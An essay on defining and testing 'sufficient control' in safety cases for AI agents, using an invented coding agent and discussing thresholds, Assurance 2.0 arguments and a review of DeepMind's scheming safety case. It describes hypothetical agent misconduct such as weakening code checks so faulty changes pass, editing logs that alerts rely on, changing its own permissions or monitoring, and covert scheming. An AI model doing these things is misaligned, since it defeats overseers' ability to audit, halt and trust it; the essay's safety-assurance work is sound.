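# Making "sufficient control" testable in safety cases for AI agents

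## What a safety case claims when it says an agent is under control

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system writes the case, usually before a major decision such as whether to deploy. Someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate.

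*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to problems with design rules. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show safety by following specific rules for their products. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push a company to assess the safety of its whole system. Under a safety case, the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the company argues convincingly that it is safe. According to the paper, practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they are, and critics think they can give false assurance.

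Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objectives are the requirements the system must meet to count as safe enough. In their sketch for a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems), the risk is unacceptable if the system's yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds: which version of the system is covered, who can use it, which safeguards run, and what change would require a new case. The arguments break an objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence is the observable facts that support those claims, such as test results, outside testers' reports and expert judgements.

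Few early safety cases for AI will have an objective as exact as the one in that sketch. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to start with broad, qualitative objectives, such as that the system poses no unacceptable risk where it is deployed, and to move towards specific, quantitative ones as methods improve. Until then, reviewers will have to decide much of what an objective means.

Developers usually set out the argument in one of two notations. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a web page by Adelard, which devised the notation of that name, describes three elements: a claim that a reader can assess as true or false, an optional argument that explains the approach to supporting it, and a reference to the evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), defined in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), uses diagrams in which claims,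 drawn as "goals", are supported by narrower goals and finally by references to evidence. Other symbols show context, assumptions and reasoning. For AI, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites recent safety cases in CAE, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses GSN for a case whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Neither notation makes a claim true, but a well-drawn diagram lets a reader see what the developer asserts and where to challenge it.

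### Agents and control

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps with limited human direction. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. Some of these steps make changes before anyone has looked at the result, whereas a chatbot only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it.

An agent is under control when authorised people can constrain, audit, reverse and halt what it does in time to prevent serious harm. Constraining an agent means limiting in advance what it may access or change, auditing means finding out what it did, reversing means undoing a change, and halting means stopping the agent while it runs. The four verbs come from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which defines loss of control for AI systems used inside the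 company that develops them. Under that definition, people at the company have lost control when they can no longer reliably do these four things to the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment.

The words "in time" are an important part of the definition. Carlucci and colleagues describe a failure in which safety staff have the authority to shut down an agent and their command works, but they issue it after the agent has produced harmful output, too late to prevent the harm. Auditing can also come too late. According to the same paper, Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may arrive after a colleague has accepted the agent's code.

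Researchers also define "loss of control" in other ways. Some reserve it for a permanent and irrecoverable loss of human oversight, some apply it to temporary departures from intended behaviour, and the research organisation Apollo Research treats it as a spectrum. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to address loss-of-control risks, but Carlucci and colleagues find that neither defines the term completely enough to guide consistent oversight. A developer who writes a safety case therefore has to supply its own definition.

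### "Sufficiently strong", and how strong that is

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) introduced an influential classification of AI safety arguments into four kinds, illustrated by ways to show that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability) or might be in jail (control). A robber who could take the diamond might be firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness), or the owner might hire a security firm and rely on its manager's word that the diamond is safe (deference).

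In this scheme, an argument from control pessimistically assumes that some of the AI systems and their users are looking for the best available way to cause a catastrophe. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists the ways of getting around the restrictions. The developer then has to show that the systems and users could not carry them out.

The paper's abstract names this kind of argument "sufficiently strong control measures". Clymer and colleagues define sufficient strength by outcomes. The measures are strong enough if users and AI systems cannot evade them to cause an unacceptable outcome, and the whole deployment is acceptable if the probability of catastrophe stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%. Neither criterion sets a level for the controls themselves, such as how quickly a shutdown must work or how thorough a review must be. An assessor cannot tell from a log of reviewed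 code changes whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 1%. Clymer and colleagues saw the need for something firmer, and recommended that regulators publish guidelines for assessing safety cases and turn them into hard standards where they can.

Later that year, Buhl and colleagues adopted the same four kinds of argument. They expected the first safety cases to rely on inability, because developers had no well-established methods for supporting the other three. Once a system has dangerous capabilities, its developer can no longer argue inability and must argue that something keeps those capabilities from causing harm. Buhl and colleagues considered safety cases well suited to subjective claims such as "the safeguards are sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk". They also predicted significant disagreement about what makes a safety case adequate, and called for work towards a shared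 standard.

### A requirement with three faults

In an invented example, a software company runs a coding agent that can propose changes to the company's code and, with approval, merge them into the shared version from which the company builds its products. The requirement in the safety case is that "staff keep sufficient control over the agent". The company's control claim is its assertion that it meets this requirement. An assessor, a person or body that judges whether a claim in a safety case has adequate support, has to say whether the company is right.

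The requirement is vague, ambiguous and missing parameters, and fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. A narrower claim from the same invented safety case, "staff can halt the agent quickly", shows the difference between them.

"Quickly" is vague because it has borderline cases, where informed people cannot say whether it applies. A two-second shutdown is quick and a day-long one is not, but at four minutes two engineers may agree on every fact about the shutdown and still disagree about whether it was quick. To settle this they need a cutoff, a rule for doubtful cases, or someone with the authority to decide, rather than more investigation. If they set the cutoff at 60 seconds, a shutdown that takes 61 fails, although the extra second barely changes the risk.

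"Halt the agent" is ambiguous. It can mean that the agent issues no further commands, or that everything it has started also stops. The GSN standard illustrates this kind of ambiguity with a warning light that "shall flash momentarily". A British reader expects one short flash, while an American may expect the light to flash soon. Choosing one meaning and writing it down fixes the problem, but adding a number does not. Suppose the company changes "quickly" to "within 60 seconds". In a drill, the agent stops issuing commands after five seconds, but a job it launched runs for another ten minutes. One assessor records a pass and the other a fail, and both have applied the time limit correctly because it doesn't specify what must stop.

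The claim also doesn't specify which staff can halt the agent, on which machines, or at what hours. Philosophers of language discuss a similar gap in sentences such as "John is ready", which leaves open what John is ready for. *From the strange to the bizarre*, a reply to the philosophers Cappelen and Lepore, treats the sentence as falling short of a complete proposition, whereas Cappelen and Lepore hold that it expresses the proposition that John is ready. An assessor doesn't need to settle that dispute, because nobody can check whether John is ready without knowing what he is supposed to do. Similarly, nobody can check whether control is "sufficient" without knowing which harm it must prevent, where, and for how long.

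The missing information can be added in GSN, which has a symbol for context. The standard's worked example claims that an industrial press is "acceptably safe to operate" in a named plant. Three context boxes point to descriptions of the press's design, its operation and the plant. The boxes specify what the claim is about but don't define "acceptably safe". The working group accepts this at the top of a diagram because it expects the argument below to give the phrase its meaning. If that argument is just as loose, the phrase remains undefined.

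Theorists in many fields have found it useful to separate ambiguity from vagueness, underspecification and sensitivity to context, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The overview chapter *Ambiguity and vagueness* stresses that ambiguity and vagueness need different tools of analysis. Engineering guidance separates them less strictly. The GSN standard has an entry for each, but its entry on vagueness discusses the word "software", which may refer to one application, a whole embedded system or computer programs in general. That is mainly a problem of ambiguity, because the reader has to know which meaning the author intends. The same entry lists fourteen words that an author should define in verifiable terms, including "appropriate", "effective" and "timely". "Sufficient" is not on the list, and claims in the standard's own example describe several hazards as "sufficiently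 mitigated".

Defining control as the ability to constrain, audit, reverse and halt repairs part of the coding agent's requirement. It rules out, for example, a reading on which staff have control because the company's policy puts them formally in charge. It leaves "sufficient" untouched, and each of the four verbs brings questions of its own. Two competent assessors with the same documents in front of them could answer all of these differently:

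| Question about the coding agent | One assessor's answer | Another assessor's answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose control counts? | That of the engineers who work with the agent | That of whoever is on duty, nights included | Missing parameter |
| Sufficient to prevent what? | A faulty product reaching customers | Any unauthorised change to the code | Missing parameter |
| On which systems? | The shared code | The shared code and every machine the agent can reach | Missing parameter |
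| For how long does the verdict hold? | One year | Until the company changes the model behind the agent | Missing parameter |
| What is an approval? | A member of staff has authorised the merge | A member of staff has examined the change and agrees with it | Ambiguity |
| What does it mean to reverse a change? | To restore the earlier code | To restore the code and repair the damage it did | Ambiguity |
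| How well must a reviewer understand a change? | Well enough to explain its purpose | Well enough to have written it | Vagueness |
| How fast is fast enough for a halt? | Within minutes | Within seconds | Vagueness |

Assessors may also disagree about whether strength in one of the four abilities can make up for weakness in another. If the company can undo any merge in a minute but needs an hour to stop the agent, one assessor might let the quick reversal make up for the slow stop. Another might read the definition as four separate conditions and fail the company because it stops the agent too slowly. The definition joins the verbs with "and", which favours the stricter reading, but it does not specify how much of each ability is enough.

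Professional methods do not remove such differences. Carlucci and colleagues applied three established hazard analysis techniques to a coding agent much like this one. They warn that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw the system's boundaries differently and find a different set of hazards, though they did not measure how large the differences would be. In their view, the techniques make such judgements easier to inspect but cannot eliminate them.

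People hold three main views on how to make a requirement like the company's testable. The first is that the parties should fix numerical thresholds in advance, so that a measured result determines pass or fail. The second is that the developer should define the terms inside the structured argument, where critics can raise defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. The third is that the standard should stay qualitative, and independent reviewers should judge whether the company meets it.

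## The view that thresholds should be numbers fixed in advance

Supporters of numerical thresholds want the company and its assessor to agree, before any testing, on what measured result would count as a failure. A threshold is the measured value at which the verdict changes or somebody has to act. For the coding agent, they would replace "sufficient control" with limits on how often the agent exceeds its authority and how long staff take to stop it.

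The main attraction of a numerical threshold is that a company can fail to meet it. Suppose tests show that the agent does something serious without authorisation in one run out of 4,000. If the safety case promises only sufficient control, the company can report this rate and argue that control is still sufficient. An assessor who disagrees has nothing in the safety case to point to. If the safety case sets a limit of one run in 10,000, the agent fails because its rate is two and a half times the limit. The company may still think the limit is too strict, but it has to argue openly for changing it.

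Setting the number early also constrains the developer. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they have estimated it. A limit set before the estimate makes this harder. The limit also ties the estimate to a decision, so a company cannot commission a risk assessment and then carry on as before.

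Finally, outsiders can check a number. Anyone with the agent's logs and a definition of failure can repeat the count without knowing what the company's managers believed. Outsiders can also see when a company loosens its standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. xAI, which develops the Grok models, included specific capability thresholds in its draft safety framework but dropped them from the final version of August 2025. Its Grok 4 model exceeds the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The draft was not binding, so its thresholds did not constrain xAI, but they let critics notice the change.

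### Compute, capability, outcomes and risk

Developers and regulators set thresholds on several quantities, some much closer to harm than others. The furthest from harm is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and gives their developers extra duties. Compute is easy to measure and can be forecast before training begins. But it is a poor guide to what a model will do in a particular company, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

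A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safety measures or stop. For the coding agent, it might be the ability to find and exploit a security flaw in the company's servers. Capability affects harm more directly than compute does, but harm also depends on who uses the system and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Some researchers use "red line" only for a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

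Some companies name the outcome they want to prevent. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's threshold for misuse, which is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These figures give the severity of an outcome but not the probability of it that the company would accept, so an assessor cannot use them to fail a system before the disaster happens.

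A risk threshold includes the missing probability. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind because they limit risk itself, which is what society cares about. A regulator can also apply the same limit to different dangers, whereas separate capability thresholds for hacking and persuasion might unintentionally permit very different levels of risk.

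Unfortunately, nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why the systems fail, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold, which developers can test more reliably. The developer proceeds as follows:

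1. It decides how much risk is acceptable, for instance a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills many people.
2. It builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to the harm. One path might run from a model that gives useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, through a group that obtains and releases one, to the deaths.
3. It estimates the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

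That level becomes the capability threshold, and a model that reaches it needs the safeguards. The developer then tests for the capability instead of estimating the probability of disaster again before each decision. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to work out which safety requirements plants should meet.

This method moves the uncertain estimate to an earlier stage, where people have more time to examine it, but does not remove it. If the risk model omits a path to harm, the capability threshold will be too lenient, however carefully the developer tests against it. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely the harm was, which can make a threshold too strict. For these reasons they recommend that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without settling them. This position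 is weaker than the view that measured results should determine pass or fail.

### Turning "sufficient control" into an acceptance criterion

A control claim needs a threshold for how well the safeguards and the staff perform. Stelling and colleagues pair two measurements, following a scheme from earlier work by Campos and others. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a score on a test of hacking ability. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. When a model's risk indicator reaches a given level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level.

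The coding agent's requirement can become a control indicator with a limit. The full pass condition, called an acceptance criterion, includes the quantity, the limit, the conditions, the required confidence and how long a pass remains valid. The values below are invented.

The company starts with the requirement that "staff keep sufficient control over the agent" and asks what an assessor would see if that were false. The assessor might see the agent do something it had no permission to do, or see staff try and fail to stop it. The company therefore rewrites the requirement as "The agent takes no consequential action outside its written authorisation, and staff can halt it."

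No company can promise that something will never happen, so the next draft sets limits: "Fewer than 1 run in 10,000 contains a consequential action outside written authorisation, and staff halt the agent within 60 seconds in at least 99% of drills." A run lasts from when someone assigns the agent a task until the agent finishes or stops.

The unit matters as much as the limit. The draft allows a breach in one of every 10,000 runs. If the company instead allowed one breach per 10,000 actions, and a run contained 200 actions, about one run in 50 could contain a breach, which is 200 times as many. Other industries choose units that suit their activities, such as flight-hours in aviation and reactor-years in nuclear power.

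The company has to define when the clock starts for the halting limit and what must have ended before the clock stops. If the clock starts when an engineer presses the stop button, the drill does not measure how long the engineer took to notice the problem, so the company starts it at the alert and stops it when the agent and every job it launched have ended.

The remaining fields specify which system the result covers, how the company obtains it and what happens next. A confidence of 95% means that an agent whose true rate of breaches is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. Demonstrating that takes tens of thousands of test runs. The finished criterion looks like this:

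| Field | Unauthorised actions | Halting |
|---|---|---|
| System version | A numbered release of the agent, including its model, instructions and tools | The same release, with the current shutdown tools |
| Operating conditions | The company's code and servers, with monitoring switched on | The same systems, on every shift |
| Event counted | A consequential action outside written authorisation | The agent and all its jobs stop within 60 seconds of the alert |
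| Unit of count | One run | One drill |
| Limit | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | At least 99% |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Test | An outside tester gives the agent randomly chosen past tasks in a copy of the company's systems and checks the logs | An outside tester triggers alerts without warning the staff on duty |
| Period of validity | Six months, or until the release changes | Six months, or until the release or the shutdown tools change |
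| Consequence of failure | The agent loses permission to merge code until a corrected release passes | The same |

The criterion settles most of the questions the two assessors could have disagreed on, but it covers only two of the four abilities that make up control. An agent could pass both tests while making changes that nobody can trace or undo, so the company also needs limits for auditing and reversing changes.

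One word in the table is still vague. Assessors will agree that deleting the customer database is consequential and that correcting a spelling mistake in a comment is not, but they may disagree about an agent that installs an unapproved piece of software and removes it a minute later. The company can settle such cases by listing the actions that count:

- merging code without a recorded approval
- deleting or overwriting data outside the agent's own working copy
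- installing software on a shared machine
- changing the agent's permissions or the monitoring of its runs
- using a password or access key that staff did not issue for the task
- sending code or data outside the company

Using the list, an assessor compares the log with six descriptions and no longer has to judge how much an action mattered. The brief installation counts, even if it did no damage. However, the list misses harmful actions that nobody thought of. For example, an agent might weaken one of the automated checks on the company's code so that faulty changes pass, which none of the six descriptions covers. The company could reverse the rule by listing harmless actions, such as reading files, and counting everything else. The reversed rule would count the weakened check, but it would also count many trivial actions, which would push the total over the limit.

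"Written authorisation" also has to be defined carefully. If the agent's instructions permit "whatever steps the task requires", almost every action is authorised and the agent will pass easily. The authorisation has to name the actions and systems it covers, and the company should not be able to widen it after seeing the results. Precise rules can also tempt a developer to follow their wording but not their purpose.

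The company also needs a reason for choosing 1 in 10,000. It could derive one from a risk threshold, much as Koessler and colleagues derive a capability threshold. Suppose the company accepts at most a 1% chance per year that the agent causes serious harm. It expects 100,000 runs a year, and it estimates that one breach in 1,000 would cause serious harm before staff could intervene. The yearly risk at the limit is then approximately:

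100,000 runs × 1/10,000 breaches per run × 1/1,000 harms per breach = 1/100

The calculation gives assessors something to challenge. Tests can measure the rate of breaches, but the estimate that one breach in 1,000 causes serious harm may be little more than a guess. If the true figure is one in 100, an agent at the limit has roughly a one in ten chance of causing serious harm each year. The risk also doubles if the company doubles its use of the agent, even though the agent still passes, so a limit per run should come with a cap on the number of runs.

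A company that wants to launch its product has a reason to choose a low estimate of its risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify such estimates, or require companies to break a risk into separate events and have different assessors estimate each one. For the coding agent, one group could estimate how often breaches occur and another how often a breach leads to harm, with neither group knowing which estimates would allow the launch.

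### Claiming to be as safe as the previous version

A company that cannot defend an absolute limit may prefer a comparison. The taxonomy in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a "marginal safety claim" for developers who cannot quantify absolute safety but can infer relative safety. The paper's example is a claim that a system is at least as safe on relevant tests as the previous deployed version or another comparator. For the coding agent, the company would claim that the new release exceeds its authority no more often than the old one.

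Comparing the two releases is practical because the company can give both the same tasks and does not have to estimate how often a breach leads to harm. If the tasks are somewhat easier than real work, each release's measured breach rate will be too low, but the comparison may still be fairly sound because the tasks are easier for both.

The company still needs to define the event, the unit and the test. It also needs to set a number for how much worse the new release could be before the claim fails, because no finite test can prove that two rates are exactly equal. If it tolerates an increase of up to 10% each time and always compares a release with the previous one, the rate of breaches could be about 2.6 times the original after ten releases, even though each one passed. The company can prevent this drift by comparing every release with the same early version, or by adding an absolute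 limit.

A comparison with an older system is also reassuring only if the older system was safe. In the 112 studies that *A Structured Approach* reviews, comparative claims frequently rely on a baseline without establishing whether it had been shown to be safe. If the previous coding agent was dangerous and the company was lucky enough to avoid harm, a new agent could be just as dangerous and still count as "at least as safe".

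Comparisons with competitors are riskier still. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let each company judge its safeguards partly by what rivals do. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer had the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. Even if each company used such a clause reasonably, standards could fall across the industry. Koessler and colleagues warn of the same problem when a company includes its rivals' expected future systems in the baseline, since every company can then cite the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

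Percentages can also mislead. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating an increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Expert support, company practice and the EU Code

Experts have supported thresholds, though not clearly numerical ones. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements, and 166 took part. Most of the invitations went to an OECD network of policy experts, and the rest to other AI researchers. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also thought thresholds should come with a justification and allow for uncertainty, and that neither companies nor governments should set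 them alone.

Schuett and colleagues asked survey participants whether thresholds should be quantitative, but did not include this in their summary of agreed qualities. Participants did not agree on how to justify particular thresholds or on how many levels there should be. Some doubted that thresholds suit advanced AI at all, given how hard the measurements are. Schuett and colleagues caution that they never directly asked whether thresholds were appropriate, and that their questions may have implied they were. The survey is therefore better evidence about what experts want from a threshold than about whether they would prefer one to a standard in words.

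Companies' written policies contain few of the numbers that supporters of fixed thresholds want. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 51% overall. It would have scored only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds, so companies could not fix this part by copying one another.

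No company stated a risk tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. None scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Eight of the 12 scored zero on whether they said what level of safeguards against loss of control would be enough. OpenAI scored highest on this, at 50%, for describing how a safe model should behave, but it gave no measurable limit.

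Numbers did appear in a few places. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is met when progress equivalent to one model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts several months. An assessor can check the fraction, but people can still disagree about what "generation" and "several" mean, as they can about "consequential".

These scores describe what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The criteria also give a company credit for having a threshold without testing whether it is a good one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. SaferAI helped to write the framework of one company it scored, G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

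European regulation has moved partway towards thresholds fixed in advance. Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be based on model capabilities, although they may also incorporate risk estimates or other measures, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. Developers may use other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk and the Code does not name that risk.

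The developer must then explain how these criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that people get around. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which partly serves the same purpose as the coding agent's period of validity.

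The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and it lets developers express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that developers choose their own level but that fixing it beforehand prevents them from adjusting it when they want to deploy. This somewhat overstates the constraint, because a developer can still change its thresholds by updating its framework, as long as it records what changed and why and gives the new version to the regulator, the EU's AI Office, within five business days of confirming it.

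The Code is of limited use for a control claim. It covers models, and the surrounding system matters mainly because it affects a model's risk. The tiers are based on what a model can do, while the Code requires safeguards to be "appropriate", including "sufficiently robust" against attack. A developer could comply with the rules on tiers and still have to decide for itself what counts as sufficient control over an agent.

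### The objection that any number is arbitrary

Critics object that a numerical limit treats nearly identical cases differently. If the limit is one breach of authorisation per 10,000 runs, an agent just under it passes and one just over it fails, although nobody who worked with both could tell them apart.

Supporters can accept this and reply that the decision still requires a threshold. The company will either let the agent merge code or refuse, so there is some rate of breaches above which it would refuse, whether or not anyone has written it down. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies already decide implicitly how much risk to accept each time they release a system. Publishing the limit lets other people dispute it before the company applies it, and the company then has to treat the next agent with the same result the same way.

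This reply justifies having a line but doesn't show where it should be. Other industries give limited guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The first figure comes from British limits for transporting dangerous substances and the second from Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch for a frontier AI system, one in ten million, falls between them.

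Regulators agree more closely about the risk of death to an individual, which many limit to one in a million per year. However, most appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, so their agreement may reflect copying more than independent judgement. Few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. If a company derives its limit from the harm it expects, as in the calculation for the coding agent, critics can at least challenge its assumptions.

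Setting two limits instead of one can make the exact position of each less important. Many industries set an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower one, below which no further action is necessary. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The company could withdraw the coding agent if breaches occurred in more than one run in 1,000, and approve it without further work if they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000. In between, it would have to keep improving its safeguards, so an agent just over the lower limit would need more work instead of being banned. But someone would have to decide when a further improvement was no longer worth its cost, and critics have called that test vague too.

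## The view that terms should be defined inside a structured argument

Of the nine fields in the coding agent's acceptance criterion, only the limit and the confidence are plain numbers. Most of the others describe things such as the release, the systems it runs on and the event that counts as a failure. Safety engineers who favour structured arguments think these descriptions matter more than the limit. A rate of one breach in 10,000 runs means little until someone has defined the system, its surroundings and the harm to prevent, and has explained why a low rate of breaches would prevent that harm. The criterion contains definitions but no explanation, so an assessor cannot learn from it why the company counts six kinds of action and not ten, or why the agent's behaviour on past tasks should predict its behaviour on new ones.

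These engineers would write the explanation first and use it to decide what to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that what engineers can measure is usually far from what they want to know. They can count how many objects a car's vision system identifies correctly, but they want to know whether the car is safe. A series of claims has to connect that count to the car's safety, and the terms in each claim have to be defined. Even the claim that a system "performs correctly" in tests depends on a description of correct behaviour.

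A safety case also needs to define the model's surroundings. An AI system usually combines models with ordinary software, hardware and human operators (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*), so its safety depends on more than the model. The same rate of breaches would be more dangerous at a company that makes medical devices than at one that makes games.

### How Assurance 2.0 gives a vague claim a meaning

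Assurance 2.0 is a stricter version of the claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) notation. In it, Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of argument step. Concretion makes a general claim more precise. Substitution replaces a claim about one property or description of the system with a claim about another. Decomposition and calculation divide a claim into parts, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to test results or other observations.

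For the invented coding agent, the top-level claim might be the original requirement, "staff keep sufficient control over the agent". The company would then use these steps:

1. **Concretion.** It replaces the requirement with a precise claim: for the next six months, engineers on duty can constrain, audit, reverse and halt the current release, on the company's code and servers, in time to stop any unapproved change from reaching a customer.
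2. **Decomposition.** It divides this claim into four, one for each ability.
3. **Substitution.** It replaces the claim that engineers can halt the agent in time during a real incident with the claim that they halt it, and every job it launched, within 60 seconds in at least 99% of unannounced drills.
4. **Evidence incorporation.** It attaches the records of the drills.

This argument also uses the 60-second limit from the acceptance criterion, so supporters of this view can accept numerical limits. Unlike supporters of fixed thresholds, they ask for a written justification of every step. To justify the concretion, the company must explain why anyone who accepts the precise claim should also accept that control is sufficient. An assessor who thinks staff must also stop the agent from copying customers' personal data can then object to that step, even if every drill succeeded.

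A justification often depends on side-claims, which are conditions that must hold for the step to work. Dividing an argument by hazard, for example, requires a side-claim that all the hazards have been found. The company's substitution needs one that drills resemble real incidents and another that serious harm takes longer than 60 seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive where possible, so that if the lower claims and side-claims are true, the upper claim must be true. They want doubts stated explicitly, and a step that only makes the upper claim likely leaves some doubt unstated.

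Terms must also keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If the upper part relies on the claim that all the agent's jobs stop, the lower part must support that claim, not the weaker claim that the agent issues no more commands. Bloomfield and Rushby report that many safety arguments use words inconsistently, and they were exploring whether language models could make the wording more consistent.

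Safety case writers can take some definitions from existing work. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an existing example in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The example breaks this down into four questions: whether Tim meets the legal requirements, whether he has had an accident, whether he has a reputation for safe driving, and whether anything in his life might currently make him drive less safely. Under Assurance 2.0, the father would cite a separate account by people who study young drivers instead of defending this list himself. He would then argue only that the account, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a theory, is credible and applies to Tim.

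### Defeaters and residual doubts

A reviewer who disagrees with a step attaches a defeater to it. For the drills, a defeater might be that the alert depends on a log the agent can edit. The company then has to investigate, and may refute the defeater, protect the log, or weaken its claim. Whatever it does, the doubt and the answer stay on record for later assessors who have the same worry. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the people who write a case to look hard for defeaters themselves, because people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe.

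Their prototype software treats a step as accepted unless someone attaches a defeater. This saves work, but an assessor who skipped a step leaves the same record as one who checked it and agreed.

Some doubts will remain however long the company investigates. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults. Its designers may have good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission, but three faults could still occur. The people writing the safety case then estimate how likely this is and how bad it would be. Someone must consciously decide whether to accept the risk and record the decision in the case.

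The work is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. "Credible" has borderline cases of its own, and Bloomfield and Rushby rely on human judgement to decide whether the justification for a step is good enough. Authors can add numerical estimates of confidence once the logic is sound, but the verdict still depends on judgement. The method divides one large judgement, whether control is sufficient, into many smaller ones, so two assessors who reach different verdicts can at least find the step on which they disagree.

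Engineers who write a safety case for a finished system have to discover why it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this may be infeasible for systems based on machine learning, which lack the kind of design that would supply such reasons. They mention the alternative of building the surrounding system so that it requires little or no trust in the machine-learning component. This suits control claims, because the company can inspect its own permissions, backups and shutdown tools even if it can't explain how the model works.

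### What reviewers could not find in DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of its most capable models. Outside reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026). Six people each worked on the review about a day a week for three months (roughly four person-months). DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

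According to the reviewers, DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. DeepMind then cites tests suggesting that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers praised the safety case because it made a clear claim and avoided the harder problem of proving that the model's aims match its developer's. They found the tests thoughtful and commended DeepMind for releasing them. They wrote that the case was more explicit about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its own defeaters than most public justifications for deploying frontier models. DeepMind's openness also made the review possible.

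The top-level claim was that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned. According to the reviewers, DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case. In a separate paper, its researchers described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and deliberately left the exact threshold open. They said that a self-driving car crash is too ordinary to count, that human extinction clearly counts, and that society must decide about everything in between. An assessor could not tell from this whether an incident that killed 200 people would refute the claim.

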